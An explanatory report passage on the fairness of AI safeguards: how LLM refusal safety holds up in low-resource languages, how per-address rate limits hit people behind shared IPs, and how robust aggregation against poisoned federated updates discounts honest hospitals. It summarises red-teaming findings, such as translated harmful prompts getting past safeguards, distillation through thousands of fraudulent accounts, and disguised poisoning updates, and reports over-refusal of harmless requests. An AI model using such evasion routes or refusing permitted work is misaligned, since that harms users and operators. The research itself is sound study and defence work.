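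The weaker models often produced garbled, incomplete or irrelevant text, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". So Llama's score of 32.2 doesn't mean that it gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the prompts. But a test that counted only harmful answers would treat garbled text as safe, and would make the model look better protected than it is. (The judge comes from the same family as the top-scoring model, which may have helped that model's score.)

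*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, similarly found that refusal rates could not distinguish a model with working safety training from one too weak in Hausa to carry out a harmful request. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the model Aya 101 had a harmful-answer rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but according to the paper, a lower rate is evidence of safety only after a further check.

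Mistranslated questions cause a different kind of error. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to rate 945 Bengali, Chinese and Thai translations from MultiJail, a widely used test. The raters judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. One Bengali version turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. A model that explains how to warm up the car may then be marked unsafe.

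### An item-response model of refusals

Zhang and colleagues gave MultiJail's 315 requests, each in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the companies' smaller, cheaper ones. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and collected ten responses to every prompt from each configuration, or about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. On a sample of 300, its verdicts of safe or unsafe matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

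A plain failure rate can't show whether the model, the language or the prompt is to blame. Zhang and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For prompt i, model j and language L, their formula is

P(safe response) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

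- θⱼ, the model's robustness in English;
- δⱼL, how much more or less robust that model is in language L;
- βᵢ, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γL, the extra difficulty of the language, whatever the model or prompt;
- τᵢL, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language, for instance because of a bad translation;
- αᵢ, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

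In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

This example uses two invented models and two prompts, with α = 2, β = 0 and γ = 0.2. Model A has θ = 1 and δ = −0.3, so it is robust in English and weaker in the other language. Model B has θ = 0 and δ = +0.4. Prompt 1 has no gap of its own (τ = 0), while prompt 2 has τ = 0.5.

| Model | Prompt | Safe in English | Safe in the other language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
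| A | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| A | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 35% |

For model A and prompt 2, the sum in the other language is 2 × [(1 − 0.3) − (0 + 0.2 + 0.5)] = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. The value in brackets falls from 1 in English to 0 in the other language, with 0.5 of the fall coming from the prompt, 0.3 from the model and 0.2 from the language. A developer could usefully check the translation of prompt 2 before retraining the model. On prompt 1, model B is safer in the other language than in English, but still less safe than model A is in that language.

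The responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 0.1 to γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by picking the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and holding their τ close to zero. They also assumed most of the other gaps were small. They picked the 40 by a rule of thumb, and in simulations designed to resemble the real data, 2.5% to 27% of the chosen prompts did have gaps, depending on how common gaps were.

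The prompt-specific term seems to capture a real effect, since the formula predicted held-out responses with an AUC of 0.94 with the term and 0.89 without it. For a model family left out of the fitting, however, the formula's AUC was 0.83, lower than the 0.86 from a simple table of how often other models handled each prompt safely in each language.

Even after allowing for the general difficulty of each language, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were largest for topics such as theft and weapons, and smaller for discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though the worst translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Native speakers examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with very high τ and found a cultural or conceptual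 mismatch in 12. One asked for somebody's US Social Security number, an identifier that some other countries don't have.

### Models that fail most often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although researchers had expected failure rates to be highest in low-resource languages. The 22 were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali.

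Many of these 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they are not independent evidence. With one configuration per model, the count was 6 out of 16. DeepSeek's failure rate was only about 3% overall, so its higher rate in English is unlikely to matter much in practice. English also had the highest failure rate of any language across all configurations, but over a quarter of those configurations are Grok's. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

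Poor comprehension doesn't explain the Grok result. An audit of Grok's responses in English and the three low-resource languages found that only 2.2% showed that the model hadn't understood the language. Removing those responses changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues also read a sample of responses from the affected models and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

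They repeated the test with XSafety, a different set of prompts, and 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English. (Technical errors ruled out eight of Google's configurations, leaving 53.) These 22 included eight more OpenAI configurations than before and eight fewer from xAI. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but which models show it seems to depend on the test.

Nobody has a good explanation yet. The prompts may work best in English because they were written in English. Zhang and colleagues doubt this, because the same effect should then appear in every company's models. A language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, although the set is supposed to contain only harmful requests.

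### Studies that find large losses

Early studies found that safeguards failed far more often in low-resource languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into these languages raised the failure rate of one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 produced harmful content 1% of the time in English and 35% of the time in low-resource languages. They also describe GPT-5 as unsafe in Javanese, but they cite the same 2024 study, which predates GPT-5.

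Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their method builds on earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal state. To find this direction, they took the model's average internal state for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. Calling the result r(en), and the same difference in another language r(L), they calculated

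share of the English signal retained = [ r(en) · r(L) ] / [ r(en) · r(en) ]

A result of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language push the model towards its English refusal direction as strongly as English ones do, and a negative result means that they push it the opposite way. For directly translated prompts, the result was negative in six of the 12 combinations of model and language, and below 10% in all but Llama in Swahili, where it was 27%.

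This is strong evidence that the English signal barely carries over in these models, but it doesn't measure how often they give harmful answers. A model might refuse in Swahili through another internal mechanism. Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models would begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time. That figure misses refusals that are worded differently or in an unexpected language, and the models often produced repetition, corrupted Amharic script or text in the wrong language. Mistral did answer at least one harmful request in fluent Swahili.

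Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which covers 23 languages and three open models of similar size, argues that the models represent the harm but fail to act on it. This may fit the findings of Oppong and colleagues, who suspect that their models register harmful ideas without connecting them to refusal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions transfer broadly to other languages when they come from languages where safety training at least partly works, but not when they come from languages where it has largely failed.

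*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 languages. In its multilingual test, five models judged whether other people's prompts and chatbots' responses were safe, so the test didn't measure refusals. On translated prompts, no model's F1 varied by more than 0.09 between its best and worst language. On prompts based on regional rules, the difference was between 0.14 and 0.25. Those prompts follow different countries' rules, so the test may simply have been harder in some languages.

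### What could reconcile the results

The choice of model matters most. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests in English, translated variants in many other languages, and harmless requests with similar wording. The figures for six of the models are percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
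| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

Olmo ranks among the safest of the six models in English, but it has the highest rate of harmful answers in translation. Llama did worst in English, so the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found isn't limited to the companies they tested. The translated variants changed some details of the original requests, so the differences aren't purely due to language.

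The same model can give different results in different tests. Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English in this test, but *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* found its harmful-answer rate 15 points higher in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, Llama's English score matched its average across all four languages. The type of attack can make an even larger difference. Grok did worst in English in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese under one attack that Ma and colleagues tried.

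The choice of languages also matters. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of training text, and most of the 14 models in *AIR-BENCH Live* refused about as often in them as in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell the most, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, where 1 means the model always refused. The four-language score includes English, so the average for the other three was about 0.49. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their scores show that the services are protected in these languages, but not whether the models themselves would have refused.

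Losses are larger in African languages, especially for weaker models. GPT-4o Mini's harmful-answer rate was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 7 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Azime and colleagues found that the safety score fell by 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and by 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. Better comprehension probably explains part of this difference, but the stronger models may also have had more safety training in these languages.

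Small samples add noise to these comparisons. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers in English and some in every other language tested. However, the 24% rate for one set of Yoruba prompts comes from six responses counted as unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker had checked. Zhang and colleagues found that models' responses to the same prompt vary more in low-resource languages, so testing each prompt only once is less reliable in those languages.

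Translation quality probably explains less. Mistranslations distort the results for particular prompts, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues they had little effect on the overall pattern.

A model that rarely gives harmful answers may also refuse too many harmless requests. GPT-OSS 20B almost never gave a harmful answer in any language, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked. Refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili (6 of 400) and 2.0% in Zulu (8 of 400). GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

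### Training in more languages

Extra training data can help. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on their multilingual examples made models harder to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Azime and colleagues trained two small models on refusals and useful answers in African languages, and both then refused properly more often and produced less garbled text. Teaching the models to classify each request before responding helped one further but made the other worse, even in English.

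Refusal training may also make a model less useful in languages it already handles poorly. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) rated the correctness of answers from several versions of Llama on a scale of 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the original 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.67, compared with 1.71 after refusal training in a balanced mix of languages and 1.14 after refusal training only in English. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were 4.01, 3.31 and 3.48 respectively, so the balanced mix had no advantage over English-only training at that size.

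## Rate limits and blocks on shared internet addresses

A rate limit caps how many requests one source can send in a given time. Unlike filters and refusal training, it doesn't depend on what a request contains, so a user's language or dialect shouldn't matter. But operators often identify the source by its internet address, and in much of the world hundreds of people share one address, so their combined requests can reach a limit that none of them would reach alone.

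### What rate limits defend against

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still probe it by sending thousands of slightly different inputs until one gets past a safeguard. With a rate limit of 100 requests a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes at least 100 minutes, which gives the operator some time to notice. Rate limits also slow spam and other automated abuse, and they stop a few heavy users from exhausting the computing capacity that others need.

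Rate limits are also meant to prevent the copying of models, but a limit on each source does little to stop an attacker who controls many sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. A single account sending 100 requests a minute would need about 111 days to do that. Anthropic says the laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which could finish in about seven minutes at the same rate per account.

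### A per-address limit step by step

A simple limit of 100 requests a minute for each address works like this:

1. A request arrives, carrying the public internet address that it came from.
2. The server looks up how many requests it has accepted from that address in the current minute.
3. If the number is below 100, the server adds one to it and answers the request.
4. If the number has reached 100, the server returns an error or asks the user to solve a puzzle.
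5. When the minute ends, the count goes back to zero.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, limits requests by internet address for people who haven't logged in. According to its *Hub Rate limits*, in September 2025 each address could make 500 API requests and open 100 web pages every five minutes. DigitalOcean allows each address 5,000 requests an hour to its catalogue of AI models.

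Blocking is harsher, because the operator refuses everything from an address, sometimes for days.

### How many subscribers come to share an address

IPv4, the older version of internet addressing, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated addresses by the early 2010s. Internet providers with more customers than addresses turned to carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT).

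A home router gives every device in the house a private address and sends all their traffic out under one public address. With CGNAT, an internet provider does the same for many households or mobile phones. Its equipment replaces each subscriber's private address with a shared public one and records which connection belongs to whom, so that replies reach the right person. Websites receive only the shared address. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

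The number of people sharing an internet address varies a lot. In 2025, one operator wrote on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers that he puts 16 or 32 customers behind each address. Other providers put hundreds or thousands behind one.

### When ordinary use exceeds the limit

Suppose that people behind one address use the same service at the same time, and each sends two requests a minute on average, at random and independently. The total then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, the results are:

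| Users behind the address | Average requests a minute | Minutes in which they exceed the limit | Requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 80 | about 1% | under 0.1% |
| 45 | 90 | about 14% | about 1% |
| 50 | 100 | about 47% | about 4% |
| 60 | 120 | about 96% | about 17% |

A person with their own address would almost never reach the limit. Forty people sharing an address would hardly notice it, but sixty would run into it almost constantly, without anyone changing their behaviour.

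A longer window smooths out random bursts but doesn't help when average use is above the limit. With a limit of 500 requests in five minutes, forty users would almost never exceed it and sixty nearly always would. Real use is less regular than in the example because people tend to be online at the same times of day.

A per-address limit can also penalise the people who share an attacker's address more than the attacker. With a limit of 100 requests a minute, a program that sends 60 a minute from its own address never reaches the limit. If it shares an address with forty ordinary users, the total averages 140 a minute, and the server refuses about 29% of everyone's requests.

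### The Cloudflare study

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, looked for this effect in practice. In *One IP address, many users* (October 2025), Giotsas and Fayed described how they detected shared addresses and how websites treated those addresses.

They first needed addresses whose status they knew. They traced the route from each of more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world to the device's own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for CGNAT, the device was probably behind it. They also searched public records of address names for terms such as "cgnat", and checked customer and market reports to confirm that the providers used CGNAT. For virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which people usually choose to use, they took addresses from public directories and their own subscriptions.

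This gave 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 that were not shared on a large scale, according to *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues on the same work. The researchers then trained a classifier based on decision trees to tell the three types apart, using a 1% sample of web requests. Its features included the variety of browsers and sites visited and the timing of connections. The researchers measured these for each address and for the block of 256 addresses around it, because providers tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT while VPN addresses are more scattered.

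The classifier was right for 98% of the test addresses, which came from different blocks than the training addresses. In a separate check on data from a proxy service and a mobile provider, it was right 96% of the time. In most of its mistakes, it labeled a VPN or proxy address as CGNAT.

Cloudflare also scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot. The median share of requests labelled as bot traffic was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some of the other addresses carried only bot traffic. Even so, Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often. Giotsas and Fayed think this is probably because many legitimate users share each one.

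They concluded that Cloudflare's bot detection is free of this bias. The similar medians support that conclusion, but they come from Cloudflare's own bot scores. Measuring false-positive rates would require knowing which requests really came from people.

The threefold difference compares addresses, not people. The slides report that CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones, so the difference doesn't mean that websites turn away each person behind a shared address three times as often. But each time a site limits a shared address, it can affect hundreds of people. The study covers web traffic in general, not AI services alone, and doesn't report how many of the refused requests were harmless.

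### Where people share addresses

CGNAT addresses make up the largest share of a country's addresses in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. Africa also had far more distinct browsers per CGNAT address than other regions, which suggests that more people share each one. Brazil, India and the United States have the most CGNAT addresses in absolute numbers.

Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The combined internet use of many households follows a smooth daily rhythm, while a single household's use is erratic, so they looked for addresses whose hourly traffic closely fits such a rhythm. In tests on providers that give each subscriber a separate address, producing this pattern took the combined traffic of 45 to 160 addresses.

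By this measure, 41% of IPv4 requests to a large content delivery network came from 1.6% of active addresses. Among ordinary internet providers, shared addresses carried 54% of traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America, 23% in Europe and 20% in Oceania. In Nigeria they carried 83% of IPv4 traffic, almost all of it from mobile networks. The worldwide share of traffic from shared addresses rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

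The newer version of internet addressing, IPv6, has enough addresses for everyone, and people who have it can often avoid the shared address. About half of the shared IPv4 traffic comes from networks that also offer IPv6, but in Africa it is less than a fifth. (IPv6 isn't always a way out. One large American provider appears to put several mobile subscribers behind the same IPv6 block.)

Hsu and colleagues measured how much traffic comes from shared addresses, not how many people use them or how often websites block them. Together, the two studies make it likely that per-address limits block people in Africa and parts of Asia too often. Neither study measured how many people lose access to an AI service this way.

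### Alternatives and whom they exclude

The least disruptive change is to keep counting by address but raise the limit for shared ones. Cloudflare announced this for its rate-limiting product in *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) and said the increase would be cautious so that attackers couldn't bypass the limit altogether. The increase doesn't have to be proportional to the number of users. In the example above, sixty users would exceed a limit of 150 in fewer than 1% of minutes, so they don't need a limit of 6,000. People can still be wrongly limited if the detector misses their network, and an attacker behind a shared address gets the higher limit too.

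Providers could also report how many customers share their addresses. In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, published a format for this in *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths*. An earlier draft by Gasser, Bush and colleagues (2025) gives the example of 4,000 customers sharing a block of 256 addresses, or about 16 per address. Services could use such figures to adjust their limits without guessing. This only helps customers of providers that publish the figures, and Hsu and colleagues say it isn't clear how many will. A provider can digitally sign the file containing the figures to show that it is genuine, but the signature doesn't prove that they are correct.

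Limits per account avoid the problem of shared addresses for anyone who can open an account. A free Hugging Face account gets its own limit of 1,000 API requests every five minutes (paid plans get more), whereas people without accounts share a limit of 500 with others at the same address. But accounts have their own requirements. Developers need a phone number to get their first OpenAI API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, although ChatGPT users no longer need one. OpenAI may also block accounts used outside the countries it supports.

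People can also share an account limit. According to *Rate limits*, OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects, not to individual users, so pupils at a school that uses one project share a limit, much as subscribers behind one address do. Hugging Face, by contrast, gives each member of an organisation a separate limit. Attackers can open accounts in bulk, as happened in the copying campaigns against Claude.

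Identity checks make this harder by tying access to a real person. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that some products and models require an original government document from a supported country and a device with a camera. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* has similar requirements. Both companies refuse scans, digital identity cards and temporary paper IDs. These rules exclude people without a current physical document, which could include some refugees, and deter people with reason to stay anonymous. If the check includes a selfie, face-matching errors can exclude others.

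So far, these checks affect only some users. Anthropic's spokesperson said a June 2026 policy change applied to a small subset of flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Those users can appeal by proving their identity instead of losing their accounts outright. OpenAI lets people who fail its checks keep the access they already have.

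Anonymous credentials are meant to limit each person's requests without identifying them. An issuer checks something about the user, such as an account, a device or an identity document. It then signs a batch of single-use passes with a cryptographic method that hides their serial numbers from it. The user submits one pass with each request. The service can verify the signature and reject a pass that has already been used, but it can't tell from the pass who the user is, even if it works with the issuer.

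Sharing an address doesn't affect such a limit, because each person has their own supply of passes. The issuer's first check determines who is excluded. If the issuer accepts only recent phones, people with old phones get no passes, and if it requires a passport, people without one are no better off than under an ordinary identity check. Attackers may also buy passes from people who don't need them.

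### Quotas counted in tokens

A rate limit that ignores addresses can still give some groups less use of a service. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, per minute, and whichever limit a customer reaches first applies. The software that divides text into tokens often splits English words into fewer pieces than words in other languages, so customers who write in those languages can reach the token limit sooner.

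Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences and their professional translations. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali 13.7 times. Languages of other regions also need more tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found ratios of 1.56 for Bengali and 2.37 for Yoruba, and concludes that the script alone doesn't explain the difference, since Yoruba uses Latin letters.

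These studies measured tokens and calculated the effect on price or on how much text fits into a conversation. *The African Language Tax* (2026) adds longer waiting times and earlier loss of the conversation's history. None of them measured how often users run out of quota, but users whose languages need more tokens for the same text would run out sooner if the token limit is the one that applies.

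Suppose a customer may send 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, and each request and its answer together take 1,000 tokens in English. Twenty requests use 20,000 tokens in English, about 31,000 in Hindi and 100,000 in Odia, all within the limit. In Santali they would use 274,000, so the customer can send only 10 a minute. If the requests were five times as long, English speakers could still send 20 a minute, but Hindi speakers could send 19, Odia speakers 5 and Santali speakers 2. The disadvantage falls mainly on people who work with long texts and on speakers of languages that need the most tokens for the same text.

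Typing in Latin letters used to be a way around this. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi in Latin letters needed only 40% as many tokens as the same text in Hindi script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it needs 8% more, mainly because Hindi script now needs far fewer tokens. Its token ratio to English fell from 4.78 to 1.57, while Santali's rose slightly, from 12.8 to 13.7.

Operators have good reason to count tokens, because longer sequences take more computing power. If they counted only requests, a few customers with very long texts could use up the capacity. A better tokenizer avoids this trade-off because it reduces both the token count and the computing work. The Indian company Sarvam's tokenizer for its two larger models needs 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English, and 1.81 times as many for Santali. Its ratio to English was at most 2.5 for all 25 combinations of language and script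 that Arimbur and colleagues tested.

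## Defences against poisoned updates in shared training

Robust aggregation protects a model while several organisations or thousands of phones are training it together, unlike filters and rate limits, which protect a model already in use. This method gives less weight to updates that differ from the rest, so honest participants with unusual data can lose influence over the model.

### How shared training works

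Each round of federated learning has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains it for a while on its own records.
3. Each sends back only its update, the change in the model's parameters.
4. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

Shared training lets hospitals learn from each other's patients when the rules forbid them to share records. The standard way to combine updates is to average them, weighting each by the number of records its participant holds (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*).

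The server never receives the records, so it can't check how a participant produced its update. A malicious participant can train on false labels, reverse its update or send arbitrary numbers, and faulty equipment can do similar damage. Researchers call a participant that might send anything "Byzantine".

### The main rules, with four hospitals

Write Δᵢ for participant i's update, n for the number of participants and f for the number of attackers the server prepares for. The main rules are:

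plain average = (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n, or Σ pᵢΔᵢ if each participant counts by its share pᵢ of the records

median = the middle value of Δ₁, …, Δₙ, separately for each parameter

trimmed mean = the average of the n − 2f values that remain without the f largest and f smallest, separately for each parameter

Krum = the single update with the lowest score, where score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

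Another rule, centred clipping, keeps every update but limits how far each one can pull the result away from a reference point.

Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0 for one parameter, and the server is set up to defend against one attacker.

| Rule | Result if D sends 3.0 | Result if D sends 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 1.575 | 75.8 |
| Median | 1.15 | 1.15 |
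| Trimmed mean | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Centred clipping, limit of 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Krum would never choose D's update, but it needs at least 2f + 3 participants, or five in this case.

If D is an attacker, the median has worked as intended. But D may be an honest hospital whose patients differ from those at the other hospitals. Without D, the average and the median would both be 1.1, so including D moves the average by 0.475 but the median by only 0.05. The median would be the same if D had sent 1.3.

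The formal definition of a robust rule allows for this weakness. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) require that, for every set S of n − f participants,

‖result − average of S‖² ≤ κ × (variance of the updates in S)

where κ is a constant for the rule. The honest participants could be any such set. If they are A, B and C, the variance is 0.007. If A is the attacker and D is honest, it is 0.76, so the permitted squared error is 114 times as large. Allouah and colleagues also show that the attackers' effect on training grows with the differences between honest participants, and that further rounds don't remove it.

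### Tests on real hospital data

Most tests of these rules divide a standard dataset among 20 to 100 artificial participants. Medical collaborations are usually much smaller and more uneven. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used three datasets that keep their real institutional divisions: heart disease in four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions in six centres. It compared eight rules: the five above, two relatives of Krum (Multi-Krum and Bulyan), and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Across 54,214 training runs, every hospital and every pair of hospitals acted as the attacker in turn where the rule allowed it.

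Some of the rules don't work in such small groups. Bulyan needs at least seven participants to withstand one attacker, so it was unusable throughout. With four hospitals, Krum and Multi-Krum also fail, and the trimmed mean is the same as the median. No robust rule can protect four hospitals against two attackers.

Malkani measured how much each hospital influenced the model, compared with an equal share. In the heart data, the median halved the influence of the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. In the skin data, it halved the influence of the largest centre, and the smallest gained influence. In the breast cancer data, it discounted the American South most, the third largest of the six regions. The participants it discounted all had unusual updates. The results show that these rules don't always penalise the smallest participant, but four or six institutions are too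 few to show how size and influence are related in general.

Less influence also didn't always mean worse results. The table shows performance, in per cent, with no attacker present, measured as accuracy for heart disease, balanced accuracy for skin lesions and, for breast cancer, the share of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | Median | Centred clipping | Average weighted by size | Median weighted by size |
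| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart | Overall | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 74.3 | 73.8 |
| Heart | Worst hospital | 66.6 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 58.8 |
| Breast cancer | Overall | 82.0 | 79.2 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| Breast cancer | Worst region | 64.3 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Skin | Overall | 49.6 | 44.3 | 49.4 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Skin | Worst centre | 43.8 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 33.5 |

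In the heart data, the unweighted median discounted the Swiss hospital but still did better than the plain average, both overall and for the worst-served hospital. In the skin data, it did worse on both measures. However, the geometric median raised accuracy on the smallest skin centre's own patients from 76.6% to 91.3%.

### When size decides

Weighting by size, which seems reasonable because larger hospitals have more evidence, lets one skin centre determine the weighted median. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights passes one half, and that centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so the result is always its update, whatever the other five send. The second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients was 74.3% under the weighted average and 43.1% under the weighted median. The five smaller centres gained practically nothing from the collaboration,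 since they would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving. When the dominant centre attacked, its malicious update became the weighted median, and accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

Weighting can do harm even when no participant has a majority. In the heart data, the weighted median gave the Swiss hospital no influence. The weighted median scored 1 point higher overall than the unweighted median, but 11 points lower for the worst-served hospital.

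### Lost data and attack damage

A large hospital that attacks harms the model both by sending poisoned updates and by withholding its honest data. To separate the two effects, Malkani trained a control model without the attacking hospital, while the other hospitals processed the same batches of records as before. The difference between the normal model and the control measures the effect of the lost data, and any further drop is damage from the attack. The table shows both effects, in percentage points, when the largest participant attacks.

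| Rule | Heart, lost data | Heart, attack | Breast cancer, lost data | Breast cancer, attack | Skin, lost data | Skin, attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 8.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 19.1 | −0.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Centred clipping | 19.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Median weighted by size | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

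With the unweighted median, most of the loss in the heart and skin data came from missing records, so the defence had largely worked. But in the breast cancer data, the attack did nearly as much harm as the missing records under the median, and more than twice as much under clipping.

Averaged over all attackers and types of attack, the model scored 64.4% on the heart data with the median and 64.3% with the plain average, so the defence made almost no difference overall. The robust rules helped more on the breast cancer and skin data, where a single attacker lowered the score by about 9 points with the plain average but by only 1.5 to 5.5 points with the robust rules.

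One attack harmed the worst-served hospital more with the median defence than without it. The attacker sends the average of the honest hospitals' updates, shifted by one standard deviation, so that its own update looks ordinary. In the heart data, this lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the updates were combined by taking their median, and by 0.3 points when they were simply averaged.

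Malkani recommends either unweighted centred clipping or a rule that trims the updates before weighting them. Clipping barely reduced performance when all participants were honest, but it was not the strongest defence on the breast cancer data. All the models were linear, and the published margins of error cover variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from having few test patients. The Swiss hospital had 16 test patients, and only 32 patients in the breast cancer test set had died.

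### Demographic minorities

These results don't directly show which patients lose out, because a hospital isn't a demographic group. Touat and Bouchenak studied that question in 2023 with tabular data. Salazar and colleagues report that the study found standard robust rules can filter out honest participants whose data are statistically rare, which particularly affects minority groups.

A robust rule can mistake a minority's data for an attack only if the minority is concentrated among a few participants. If one hospital in ten treats nearly all of a region's migrants, its update may look like an attack and be excluded. If migrants make up a tenth of the patients at every hospital, no hospital's update stands out, so there is no reason for the rule to exclude one. The model may still work badly for migrants, but not because of the defence.

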